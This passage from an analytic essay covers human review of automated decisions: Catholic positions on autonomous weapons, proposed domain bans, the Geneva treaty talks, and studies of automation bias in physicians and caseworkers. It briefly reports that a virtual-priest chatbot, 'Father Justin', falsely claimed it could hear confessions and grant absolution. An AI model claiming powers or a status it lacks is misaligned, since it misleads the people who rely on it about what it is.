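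Green's experiments don't refute this argument, because it would hold even if the officer were no better than the program at spotting mistakes. But the city could let the program decide and employ an appeals officer with the time and authority to reopen any case. The applicant would still have someone to talk to, and might well be better off than with a clerk who signs everything and can change nothing. So the argument supports giving applicants a person they can reach who can change the result, but not, as defenders need, that this person must approve the decision before it takes effect. The exception is when the harm comes too quickly for an appeal, as it does for the tenant who loses her flat.

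### Whether churches slow adoption

Critics say that a required signature speeds up automation, but defenders can answer that religious bodies slow it down. In technology design, "friction" means a deliberate difficulty that makes people stop and think. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* argues that religious people and organisations create it in AI tools, ethics and regulation. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life led work on the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of six principles that includes a "duty of explanation" for algorithmic decisions. IBM was among its first signatories. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the foundation behind the Call, became chair of an Italian government commission on AI in January 2024 and talked openly of challenging Silicon Valley's paternalism.

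The clearest case of friction in the article concerns a chatbot. Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a virtual priest, which began claiming that it could hear confessions and grant absolution. Catholics protested, and within 48 hours the organisation's president announced that the character would become a layman called Justin. Believers had forced a change faster than most regulators could. But the change only removed the character's priesthood and left the chatbot in place, so a critic who sees religious demands as a fig leaf for automation would recognise the pattern.

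In these examples, religious people enter the argument and sometimes win a concession, but in none of them does a public agency postpone a purchase. The article acknowledges that the ethical initiatives pay little attention to enforcement, that few religious actors have backed concrete proposals for regulation, and that their effect is not yet known. It also notes that religious views have sometimes increased people's reliance on AI.

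Whether a religious demand slows an institution probably depends on what compliance requires. Needing only a signature would hardly slow a city down, but to provide all five conditions it would need more officers, a training course and managers who tolerate disagreement, and it might decide that the program was no longer worth buying.

### The cheap version

Critics can reply that, because of this difference in cost, an institution short of money will adopt the cheapest practice that lets it claim to follow the norm. They conclude that churches should judge their demand by how offices will actually carry it out, because that is what applicants will experience.

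Defenders reply that misuse does not refute a norm. Patients often sign consent forms they haven't read, and hospitals rely on the signatures when someone sues. The usual conclusion is that surgeons should explain the operation properly and check that the patient has understood, not that they should stop asking for consent.

The reply works against anyone who thinks the failures show that human judgment is worthless. It is less effective against the critics' actual complaint, which is about the effects of wording the demand loosely. That complaint has some support in the Catechism. Under paragraph 1737, a person can be blamed for an effect only if they could have foreseen and avoided it, though the paragraph does not make those conditions sufficient. Green published his survey in 2021, four years before *Antiqua et nova*, so the misuse was foreseeable when the Vatican departments wrote the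 document. The Church could also have avoided some of it by stating what a reviewer must have before her approval counts.

The critics' rejoinder gives reason to expect rubber-stamping wherever nobody inspects, but it doesn't show that institutions would still do it if an inspector could detect and stop it. For an inspector to detect it, defenders must specify which facts would show that nobody had decided, and they must do so before anything goes wrong. If they call an approval unreal only after it has gone wrong, no failure could ever count against their position, and critics would be right to suspect evasion. Leo's demand for a verifiable chain of responsibility points toward such a standard.

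An honest inspection might then find that very few offices pass, and that some could never afford to. Defenders would have to tell the offices that failed to stop using the program for refusals, because by the defenders' own account no human was making the decision.

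## The case for forbidding delegation in some domains

A legislature that expected most offices to fail such an inspection could ban the software from certain decisions altogether, even if a human signs them. Supporters of these domain bans make two arguments. The intrinsic argument is that some judgments require conscience and the recognition of the other as a person, so a machine must not make them, however accurate it is. The prudential argument is that machines make errors and the people assigned to catch those errors often miss them, so when an error would do enough harm, it is safer to do without the machine.

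Speakers often conflate the prudential and intrinsic arguments, but evidence about how well reviewers catch mistakes bears only on the prudential one. Suppose researchers tested a program that recommends military targets and found that the officers reviewing it caught every mistake. That would defeat the prudential argument against the program without weakening the intrinsic one, which doesn't depend on reviewers missing mistakes. Now suppose that the officers caught nothing and the program was hardly ever wrong. Someone worried about errors would have little to object to, but someone who holds the intrinsic argument would be alarmed because a machine would be deciding whom to kill.

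This independence limits the scope of the intrinsic argument. When an officer really weighs each target, a person is making the judgment, so the argument gives no reason to forbid the program that advised him. It counts against a signed decision only if nobody judged the case before signing, and we need evidence to know how often that happens. The intrinsic argument alone can therefore justify a ban on machines that kill on their own, but a ban on programs that make recommendations also requires evidence about reviewers.

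### Conscience and accuracy

Vatican diplomats have used the intrinsic argument for more than a decade. In a speech published in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), Archbishop Tomasi said that autonomous weapons have a "huge deficit" that respect for international humanitarian law, the law of war, cannot make up for by itself. He added that to comply with that law, the weapons would need human qualities they inherently lack. This second claim is about what machines can do, so an engineer could try to refute it by building a weapon that tells civilians from soldiers better than troops can. Even then, by his first claim, the weapon would still have the deficit.

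Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, a later Holy See representative in Geneva, explained the deficit by distinguishing choices from decisions. He said that machines produce only technical, algorithmic choices, whereas a decision requires a person to consider values and duties (Vatican News, 2024). On this view, making a program more accurate improves its choices but does not enable it to make decisions. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, likewise argues against delegation because machines have no conscience and do not understand human dignity.

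A person doesn't have to be religious to think that some decisions should never be delegated to machines. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who said that no machine should ever decide "whether a human being survives or dies". His reasons included that machines cannot understand the value of a life and that nobody can hold an object accountable.

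A sceptic can reply that war was impersonal long before computers. A gunner who shells a map coordinate never sees the people there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. But the gunner knows that he is firing now, at that place, and he can refuse. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when, or where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so nobody can refuse at the moment of the killing. The landmine is a harder case, because nobody chooses its victim either. A consistent defender of forbidding delegation should probably condemn it too. Most states have outlawed anti-personnel mines, but largely for the prudential reason that they maim civilians for years after a war.

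Pope Leo's premise does not by itself explain why he limits his ban to irreversible decisions. In a passage quoted in USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), he writes that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person, and "therefore" nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. But sentencing a shoplifter to community service also takes moral judgment, and a higher court can reverse it. If the premise were enough, Leo would have had to forbid delegating that sentence too. The limit makes more sense if he was also thinking about mistakes, because people can correct reversible ones, so the intrinsic argument seems to depend on the prudential one for its limit.

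### Who asks for which ban

The Holy See made its most detailed request in a position paper dated 19 November 2026. Payne reports in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* that it called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on developing them until states conclude one. The Holy See addressed the paper to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

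The moratorium and the permanent ban differ in scope. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the moratorium would stop the development and use of all lethal autonomous weapons. The permanent ban, a "clear and specific prohibition", would apply only to those that target human beings or that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the binding instrument would regulate the rest, which would presumably include a system that attacked only unmanned vehicles far from people. Eighteen months earlier, the Holy See Mission (2025) had told the UN that it strongly supported a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons, without making this distinction. The Holy See may have narrowed its aim to what a conference could accept, or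 may only have stated the same aim more exactly.

The Holy See's paper makes both the intrinsic and the prudential argument. RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, the fullest summary, presents the intrinsic argument as a question that comes before the law of war. Even if a weapon complied with every rule, it might still be an open question whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. The Holy See supports this with the Martens clause, a provision in the law of war under which conduct that no treaty forbids can still offend the dictates of public conscience. Its prudential argument cites self-learning systems, programming errors, biased data, cyberattacks, and opposing algorithms that trigger each other and escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene.

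The paper also contains the Church's plainest reply yet to the fig-leaf charge. According to RIIAL, the Holy See requires interfaces and procedures that give human authorities a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse the use of force. It says that nominal supervision is not real control where the pace of operations makes this impossible. It also wants documented roles, system records and operational logs, so that the people who design, train, authorise and use the weapon can answer for it. A commander who gave each target a few seconds could hardly cite this paper in his defence, whereas a welfare director might cite a loose phrase from the encyclical. However, the summary gives no minimum time for review, and the passage concerns weapons.

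Other religious groups had already joined the campaign. Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups signed an interfaith statement in 2023 calling for "urgent united action against killer robots", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Catholics usually ground human dignity in the belief that God made people in his image. Buddhists don't share that belief, so signers can evidently make the same demand for different reasons.

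Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, argues for a treaty with nearly the same structure as the Holy See's. In a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, he proposes prohibiting systems designed to target human beings and systems whose effects nobody can reliably predict or control, and strictly regulating the rest (Owuamanam, 2026). He argues from conscience rather than accuracy. Even if someone approved the use of the weapon, he writes, nobody "holds that death in conscience" when it kills.

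Owuamanam's legal precedent, the ban on poison, supports a different conclusion. He writes that poison is unlawful because no one who uses it can predict or contain whom it kills, and that autonomous weapons fail the same test. A predictable autonomous weapon would pass that test but still kill without involving anyone's conscience, so he needs his two prohibitions separately. He also makes an argument about justice that the Vatican's diplomats emphasize less. States able to build these weapons can use them without risking their own soldiers, and he expects most of the victims to live in countries that can neither build nor counter them.

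### A seller's refusal

A company can also impose a domain ban by contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025 and then refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of American citizens. The Pentagon wanted to allow all lawful uses and moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Federal agencies were ordered to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

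In The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, Charles Camosy, a moral theologian and one of the main signers, describes a brief in the case that fourteen Catholic theologians and ethicists supported. The group left the legal arguments to others and drew on the just war tradition, the body of Christian thought on when and how force may be used. They argued that killing requires people who can answer morally for it, which an algorithm cannot do, and that weapons without meaningful human oversight spread accountability thinly or remove it.

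This objection is narrower than Owuamanam's because it no longer applies if the oversight is meaningful. It is also easier to evade. An army can appoint an officer to answer for whatever the swarm does, and that officer is then accountable in some sense, although nobody chose the victims. Speaking for himself, Camosy goes further and doubts that an AI-directed drone swarm choosing who lives and who dies is properly war, since the tradition understood war as an essentially human enterprise.

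The case is close to the question in the Holy See's paper because the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful uses" makes legality the only test. The Catholic University of America reports that federal judge Rita Lin said at a hearing that the government's actions looked less like a reasonable response to a contract dispute than an attempt to punish Anthropic for its position. Her remark was about the government's conduct and does not support the theologians' view of killing. Even if Anthropic won, it would secure only a seller's freedom to refuse, and the Pentagon could buy from another company.

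### The outcome in Geneva

Only a treaty would bind every buyer and seller. The weapons convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not succeed.

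The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention's 128 states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

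Officials disagreed about the value of this outcome. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The outcome was poor for the Holy See, which had asked for a binding agreement and a moratorium in the meantime but got two more years of talks.

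### What a ban on autonomous weapons leaves out

Even a strong treaty banning autonomous weapons could allow the practice that worries critics of required signatures. A weapon no longer counts as autonomous once an officer approves each target, so an army could comply with the treaty and still attack targets from a list that nobody had examined.

Craig Albert directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) cites reporting that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas earlier doctrine had a human initiate them. He adds that a person approving a strike would find it very difficult to spot an error made early in the process. Balthasar (2026), in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots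 is harder than it sounds*, similarly argues that oversight must cover a system's entire lifecycle, not just the moment of attack.

European law already limits what police may delegate to AI. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act forbids using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime when the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

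The condition about facts means that a human signature isn't enough to qualify for the exemption. If a police force scores every resident of a district for the likelihood of committing burglary and a sergeant approves the top fifty names, his approval doesn't bring the scores within the exemption, because he had no facts about a burglary before the program produced the names. A detective who has fingerprints from a broken window may use software to help assess whether a suspect was involved. The weak point is the word "solely". In the rules that Ben Green criticised it applied to the decider, and here it applies to the evidence, but a force could exploit it in the same way by adding a little other information to the profile and arguing that it no longer relies on profiling alone.

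A weapons treaty could require the same order of events as this exemption. People would need facts tying a particular person to the fighting before any program proposed that person as a target, and software could then help them check those facts. Armies would dislike the rule because they buy such programs largely to find people they don't yet know about. But under a weaker rule, an officer would have no reason for choosing a person apart from the program's suggestion.

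A ban can also cover too much. A rule against all software that influences a strike would forbid digital maps. Emelia Probasco's distinction between finding evidence and giving a verdict would allow the maps, but it is easy to evade. A program that ranks 500 phone numbers by suspicion gives no verdict on any of them, but a tired analyst will still work down from the top until his shift ends. To prevent delegation in practice, a domain ban would have to cover scores and rankings of people as well as explicit recommendations. In the welfare office, the program could then neither mark claims for refusal nor sort them by likelihood of fraud.

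### Targeting, asylum, insurance and imaging

Few people would want such a broad ban in every domain. Whether a domain needs one depends on whether anyone can undo a wrong decision, how many decisions there are, whether the person affected can appeal in time, and how much the decisions call for mercy.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Volume | Chance of appeal | Need for mercy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
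| Choosing a person as a military target | No | Low in some wars, very high in others | None | High |
| Refusing asylum | Often not, once the person is back in the country they fled | High | Good only if removal waits for the appeal | High |
| Refusing an insurance claim for treatment | The money, yes; the missed treatment, not always | Very high | Exists, but illness may move faster | Moderate |
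| Reading a medical scan | A second reading can correct it, if it comes early enough | Very high | A second reading | Almost none |

Irreversibility, volume and the chance to appeal belong to the prudential argument, because they determine how likely a reviewer is to miss an error and how much harm the error does. Only the need for mercy belongs to the intrinsic argument, and it separates the scan from the other three cases. A radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a tumour owes the patient skill and attention, but the decision doesn't call for mercy. Recognition of the person comes later, when a doctor and the patient discuss what to do, and the Vatican's rule on treatment decisions protects that conversation. The case for banning imaging software would therefore have to be purely prudential, and good test results could defeat it.

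Targeting is the clearest candidate for a ban on delegation, because it does badly on every measure except, in some wars, volume. A soldier can also show mercy by holding his fire when he sees that a man is carrying a child or trying to surrender.

A refugee has a legal right to protection, so "mercy" is not quite the right word for asylum. But an officer often has to judge whether a woman who gives two different dates for her arrest is lying or is confused by what happened to her. That takes something close to what Leo calls recognising the other as a person. A wrong refusal can also send her back to the people who arrested her. The case for forbidding programs to propose refusals is nearly as strong here as in war, though an appeal that suspends removal would weaken the prudential half of that case.

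The two arguments lead to different laws in insurance. Most refusals depend on the terms of a policy, so the intrinsic argument is only moderately strong there. The prudential argument is strong, because insurers handle so many cases that they are tempted to approve refusals in bulk, and a delayed operation can kill. A legislature persuaded by the prudential argument should forbid each insurer from using programs to propose refusals until it shows that its reviewers can catch the wrongful ones. If a ban on letting programs choose human targets rested on conscience, similar evidence would not be grounds for lifting it.

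### The cost in accuracy

Banning an accurate system may mean accepting more mistakes. Suppose human planners kill twelve bystanders in every hundred strikes and a program would kill eight. The ban would then lead to four more deaths per hundred strikes, and the families of those four could fairly ask how they had benefited from leaving the decision to people with consciences.

A ban on software that proposes killings could still allow software that prevents them, so some of the ban's harm is avoidable. Albert mentions systems that detect when civilians suddenly surround a military target. A program that could only halt a strike would save those civilians without selecting anyone to be killed. This is compatible with the Holy See's position, since RIIAL reports that the Holy See welcomes AI for protecting civilians, early warning and verifying arms control agreements.

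The same one-way rule would help in an office, where a program could grant claims by itself while a person made every refusal. Most applicants would get their answer faster. But the officer would then see only claims that the program had declined to grant, and knowing this, she might come to count it against them. The city would have to spend the time saved by the rule on reading the remaining files, and a city short of money may prefer to keep the savings.

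It is also somewhat unclear what accuracy means in war. Testers can check whether a program mistook a tractor for a tank, but they can't check in the same way whether the deaths of three bystanders were proportionate to the destruction of a radar, because reasonable commanders disagree and there is no agreed answer to test against. Nor has anyone yet shown in the field that AI reduces harm to civilians. Albert, who believes it could, concedes that there isn't enough evidence that it does.

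If evidence showed that machines decide better, forbidding delegation would lead to some worse outcomes. Supporters of the intrinsic argument have to accept this openly, much as opponents of torture accept that a forced confession might occasionally save lives. Someone who judges policies only by their outcomes will find this intolerable, and no experiment will settle the disagreement. In medical imaging, nobody needs to accept worse outcomes for this reason, because the intrinsic argument is so weak there.

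### Rivals who ignore the ban

Albert argues that if democracies gave up AI-enabled military capabilities, they would give the advantage to authoritarian states and armed groups that recognise no such limits, and would endanger the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect. Opposition in Geneva to binding rules makes this worry reasonable. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the states most likely to build the weapons.

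Owuamanam answers that early bans have worked. States outlawed blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use had spread. The precedent is encouraging but modest, because armies could win without blinding anyone. Autonomy offers them more, because a drone that needs no link to its operator can keep flying when an enemy jams communications. The Holy See asks that human control remain possible even when communications deteriorate, which would deny armies such drones when they most want them.

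Owuamanam's figures on proliferation may be more persuasive to a general. He reports that armed drones spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty, and that over sixty-five non-state groups now have some kind of drone. If autonomous weapons spread the same way, a state that builds them first gets a few years' lead and then faces the same weapons in many more hands. That gives even powerful states a selfish reason to want a treaty, though each would still prefer that the others disarm first.

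A rival's cheating matters a great deal if the ban rests on the prudential argument, because a state has to compare the harm its own machines might do with the harm a faster enemy might do to its people. It matters much less on the intrinsic argument, since delegation that is wrong in itself does not become permissible when the other side does it.

The objection is also much weaker outside war. A country gives no advantage to foreign powers by having asylum officers read their files. Insurers do compete on cost, and one that pays people to judge each refusal may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a national law would bind both.

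### Guardrails instead of a pause

Albert disagrees with Pope Leo less than it first appears. He agrees that no one should use fully autonomous weapons, and he wants a human involved in every lethal decision. He rejects a general pause in military AI development, which he suspects Leo would prefer. The Holy See's paper, published four months after his essay, asks for a moratorium only on lethal autonomous weapons, so he could support much of it. The remaining dispute is over software that makes recommendations and waits for approval.

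Albert proposes five legally enforced guardrails for such systems: meaningful human control, a way for auditors to trace what a system did and who answers for it, rigorous tests, legal review, and oversight by elected representatives. He acknowledges that little of this exists. Most current commitments are voluntary, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. He also says that oversight means little when people mechanically approve strikes under intense time pressure.

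These admissions weaken his first guardrail. If the officer who approves a strike can't see an error made early in the process, controlling the last step will not protect the people the strike would hit, however carefully a law defines "meaningful". Their protection then depends on testing and auditing, which could catch the error where it arose. Albert can reply that this is why he asks for all five guardrails, but he would still need to show that an audit can keep up with a list that changes every hour.

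His method of enforcement is stricter than the word "guardrails" suggests. He wants Congress to authorise and fund systems only if the Pentagon shows that they meet each requirement, and to suspend funding for those that don't comply. He says the present safeguards are not enough, so a Congress that applied his conditions strictly might have to withhold money from many of the programs he wants to continue, which would pause them.

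If Congress funded them before the rules were ready, the people on the target lists would bear the risk. Under a moratorium that covered recommendations, the risk would fall on soldiers and civilians whom the software might have protected. Albert thinks pausing is more dangerous, but he says he is uneasy with that conclusion.

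## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

The fig-leaf charge and the prudential argument for bans both depend on the claim that reviewers miss too many of a system's errors. A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a system that is right. Suppose the city's program marks 1,000 claims for refusal and is wrong about 50 of them. An officer reviews and signs every decision. If she catches 20 per cent of the errors, she corrects ten. If she also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct refusals, she adds 19 new errors, and the office ends up with 59 wrong decisions instead of 50.

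The reviewer introduced more errors than she corrected, even though she looked careful and left 98 per cent of the correct refusals alone. The program made 19 correct refusals for every wrong one, so the 2 per cent of correct refusals she overturned outnumbered the wrong ones she fixed.

### The condition for a net gain

Call the machine's error rate e, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches c, and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides f. In 1,000 cases she repairs 1,000 × e × c decisions and spoils 1,000 × (1 − e) × f. Her review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

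e·c > (1 − e)·f

Dividing both sides by e·f gives c/f > (1 − e)/e. The left side is how many times likelier she is to override a wrong output than a correct one, which for this officer is ten. The right side is the number of correct outputs for each error, which for this program is 19. The same officer would do better with a worse program:

| Program's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
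|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 18 | 98 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 16 | 176 |

A reviewer who is about ten times likelier to override a wrong output than a correct one fixes as many errors as she introduces when the program errs in about 9 per cent of cases. An office that buys a more accurate program therefore needs reviewers who are better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. At an error rate of 1 per cent, they would have to be 99 times likelier to override a wrong output than a correct one just to fix as many errors as they introduce.

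By the second month, the officer approves everything, so she neither corrects the machine's errors nor adds her own. Exactly 50 errors remain, the same number as without a reviewer. A half-attentive reviewer can leave more errors than no reviewer would.

The formula gives every mistake equal weight, which few people would accept in a welfare office. The officer's ten repairs give people money they are entitled to, and her 19 spoiled decisions give money to people who aren't entitled to it. If a wrongful refusal is w times as bad as a wrongful payment, the condition becomes w·e·c > (1 − e)·f, and her review is worthwhile once w exceeds 1.9. A city concerned about tenants losing their flats could easily set w at five. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before using the formula to judge whether review is worthwhile.

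Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors as the program improves, because people check a reliable system less closely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

### Physicians who received faulty advice

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, and those with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than those who had only the instruments. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were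 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

The product did not exist, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a system that a hospital would buy. Later trials used real language models, though researchers still planted the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The recommendations were unaltered for half the physicians, and for the other half the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

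Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those offered faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some in the faulty group never saw an error. That group's average also includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice the overall gap.

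The result suggests that a training course will not solve the problem. But every physician in the trial had access to AI, so it shows only how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, not whether those with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of a remedy. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. The rating was an average from three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But part of what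 they contributed was stopping in response to a warning from other software, and an office could program that step without a physician.

### Reviewers who resist the wrong advice

Physicians don't simply follow whatever a machine recommends. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI assistant called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones.

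When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. The difference still matters for oversight, because institutions often add sources and explanations so that staff can check a system's work. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

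Chanda and colleagues measured how much CORA helped physicians, but their counts can also be used to measure how much the physicians helped CORA, which is closer to what a rule on human final decisions requires. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so c is about 34 per cent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so f is about 10 per cent. In total, the physicians made 128 errors with CORA's help, compared with 92 for CORA alone.

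In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not take CORA's correct one. Most of the loss therefore came from physicians who trusted the machine too little, rather than from over-reliance. This is a problem for critics who expect a reviewer to approve anything on her screen. Their expectation may still hold in the welfare office, where the officer sees the program's mark before she reads the application. The dermatologists, by contrast, had committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, as in the experiments that Green found promising.

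Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They registered disagreement with 44 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. If an office treated every such disagreement as an override, review would reduce errors only where the system was wrong in more than about 18 per cent of cases. But when the experts could revise their own ratings, they did so 21 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong and 17 per cent when it was right. They often recognised a problem but changed nothing. An audit that asked reviewers whether they had seen the error would therefore overstate how often they correct errors.

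### When the reviewer knows something the program doesn't

Some reviewers do better than these experiments would predict. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied real decisions by the staff who answer child-abuse calls in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had caused the county's risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that staff using the same tool also made decisions with less racial disparity than the tool alone would have produced.

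The first study is direct evidence that staff caught the tool's errors. The second is less direct, because a smaller disparity between black and white families may be fairer but doesn't show that the staff made fewer mistakes about which children were in danger. Both studies concern one county's tool, so they show that such oversight can work but not how often it does.

The county's staff had an advantage over the physicians because they could hear the caller and ask a neighbour exactly what she saw, whereas a physician in a trial usually reads the same text as the model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes this difference with a simple framework. A program predicts from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge also sees unrecorded facts, which may include real signs of remorse, but she reacts to noise as well,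 such as a defendant's demeanour or her own fatigue. She improves on the program only if she gains more from the unrecorded facts than she loses to the noise.

On this account, the benefits officer can add little even with twenty minutes for each file, because the program has already processed it. If she phoned the applicant, she might learn that he had moved in March, which would explain the mismatch in his address. A city that wanted its reviewers to catch errors might do better to let them phone applicants than to explain the algorithm to them.

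A medical trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* provides counter-evidence. General cardiologists said that 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a language model, contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unfounded statements. Cardiologists who reviewed the output usually identified the hallucinations, and the cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5 per cent may leave out those they missed. Some of the errors were also easy for a specialist with the patient's scan to check, such as a heart abnormality that the scan report never mentioned.

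### Human, machine, or both

A person reviewing software output usually performs better than a person working without software, but often performs worse than the software alone.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomized trial of this kind. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fifty physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 per cent and those with conventional resources scored 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In later trials summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI helped physicians, but physicians using it still did not reliably beat the model alone.

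Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with newer models and more realistic cases in *First, do NOHARM*, which used general physicians' actual requests for a specialist's advice. In a randomized study, 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. When they used the chatbot, they averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it and left out many of its appropriate recommendations.

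Even so, people could add something, because the physicians' errors were partly different from the machine's. Had the physicians put every recommendation from GPT-5.4 into their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot as they had used it. But a combined plan has to keep the good ideas from both, and the physicians left out many of the machine's.

Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80 per cent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A reviewer can check a recommendation on the screen, but to catch an omission she has to work out for herself what is missing, which means doing much of the work the system was supposed to save her.

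In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments to look for a general pattern. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the result depended on which was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses appeared in decision tasks and the gains in creating content. It also reports no overall effect in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, so the problem may have been fading.

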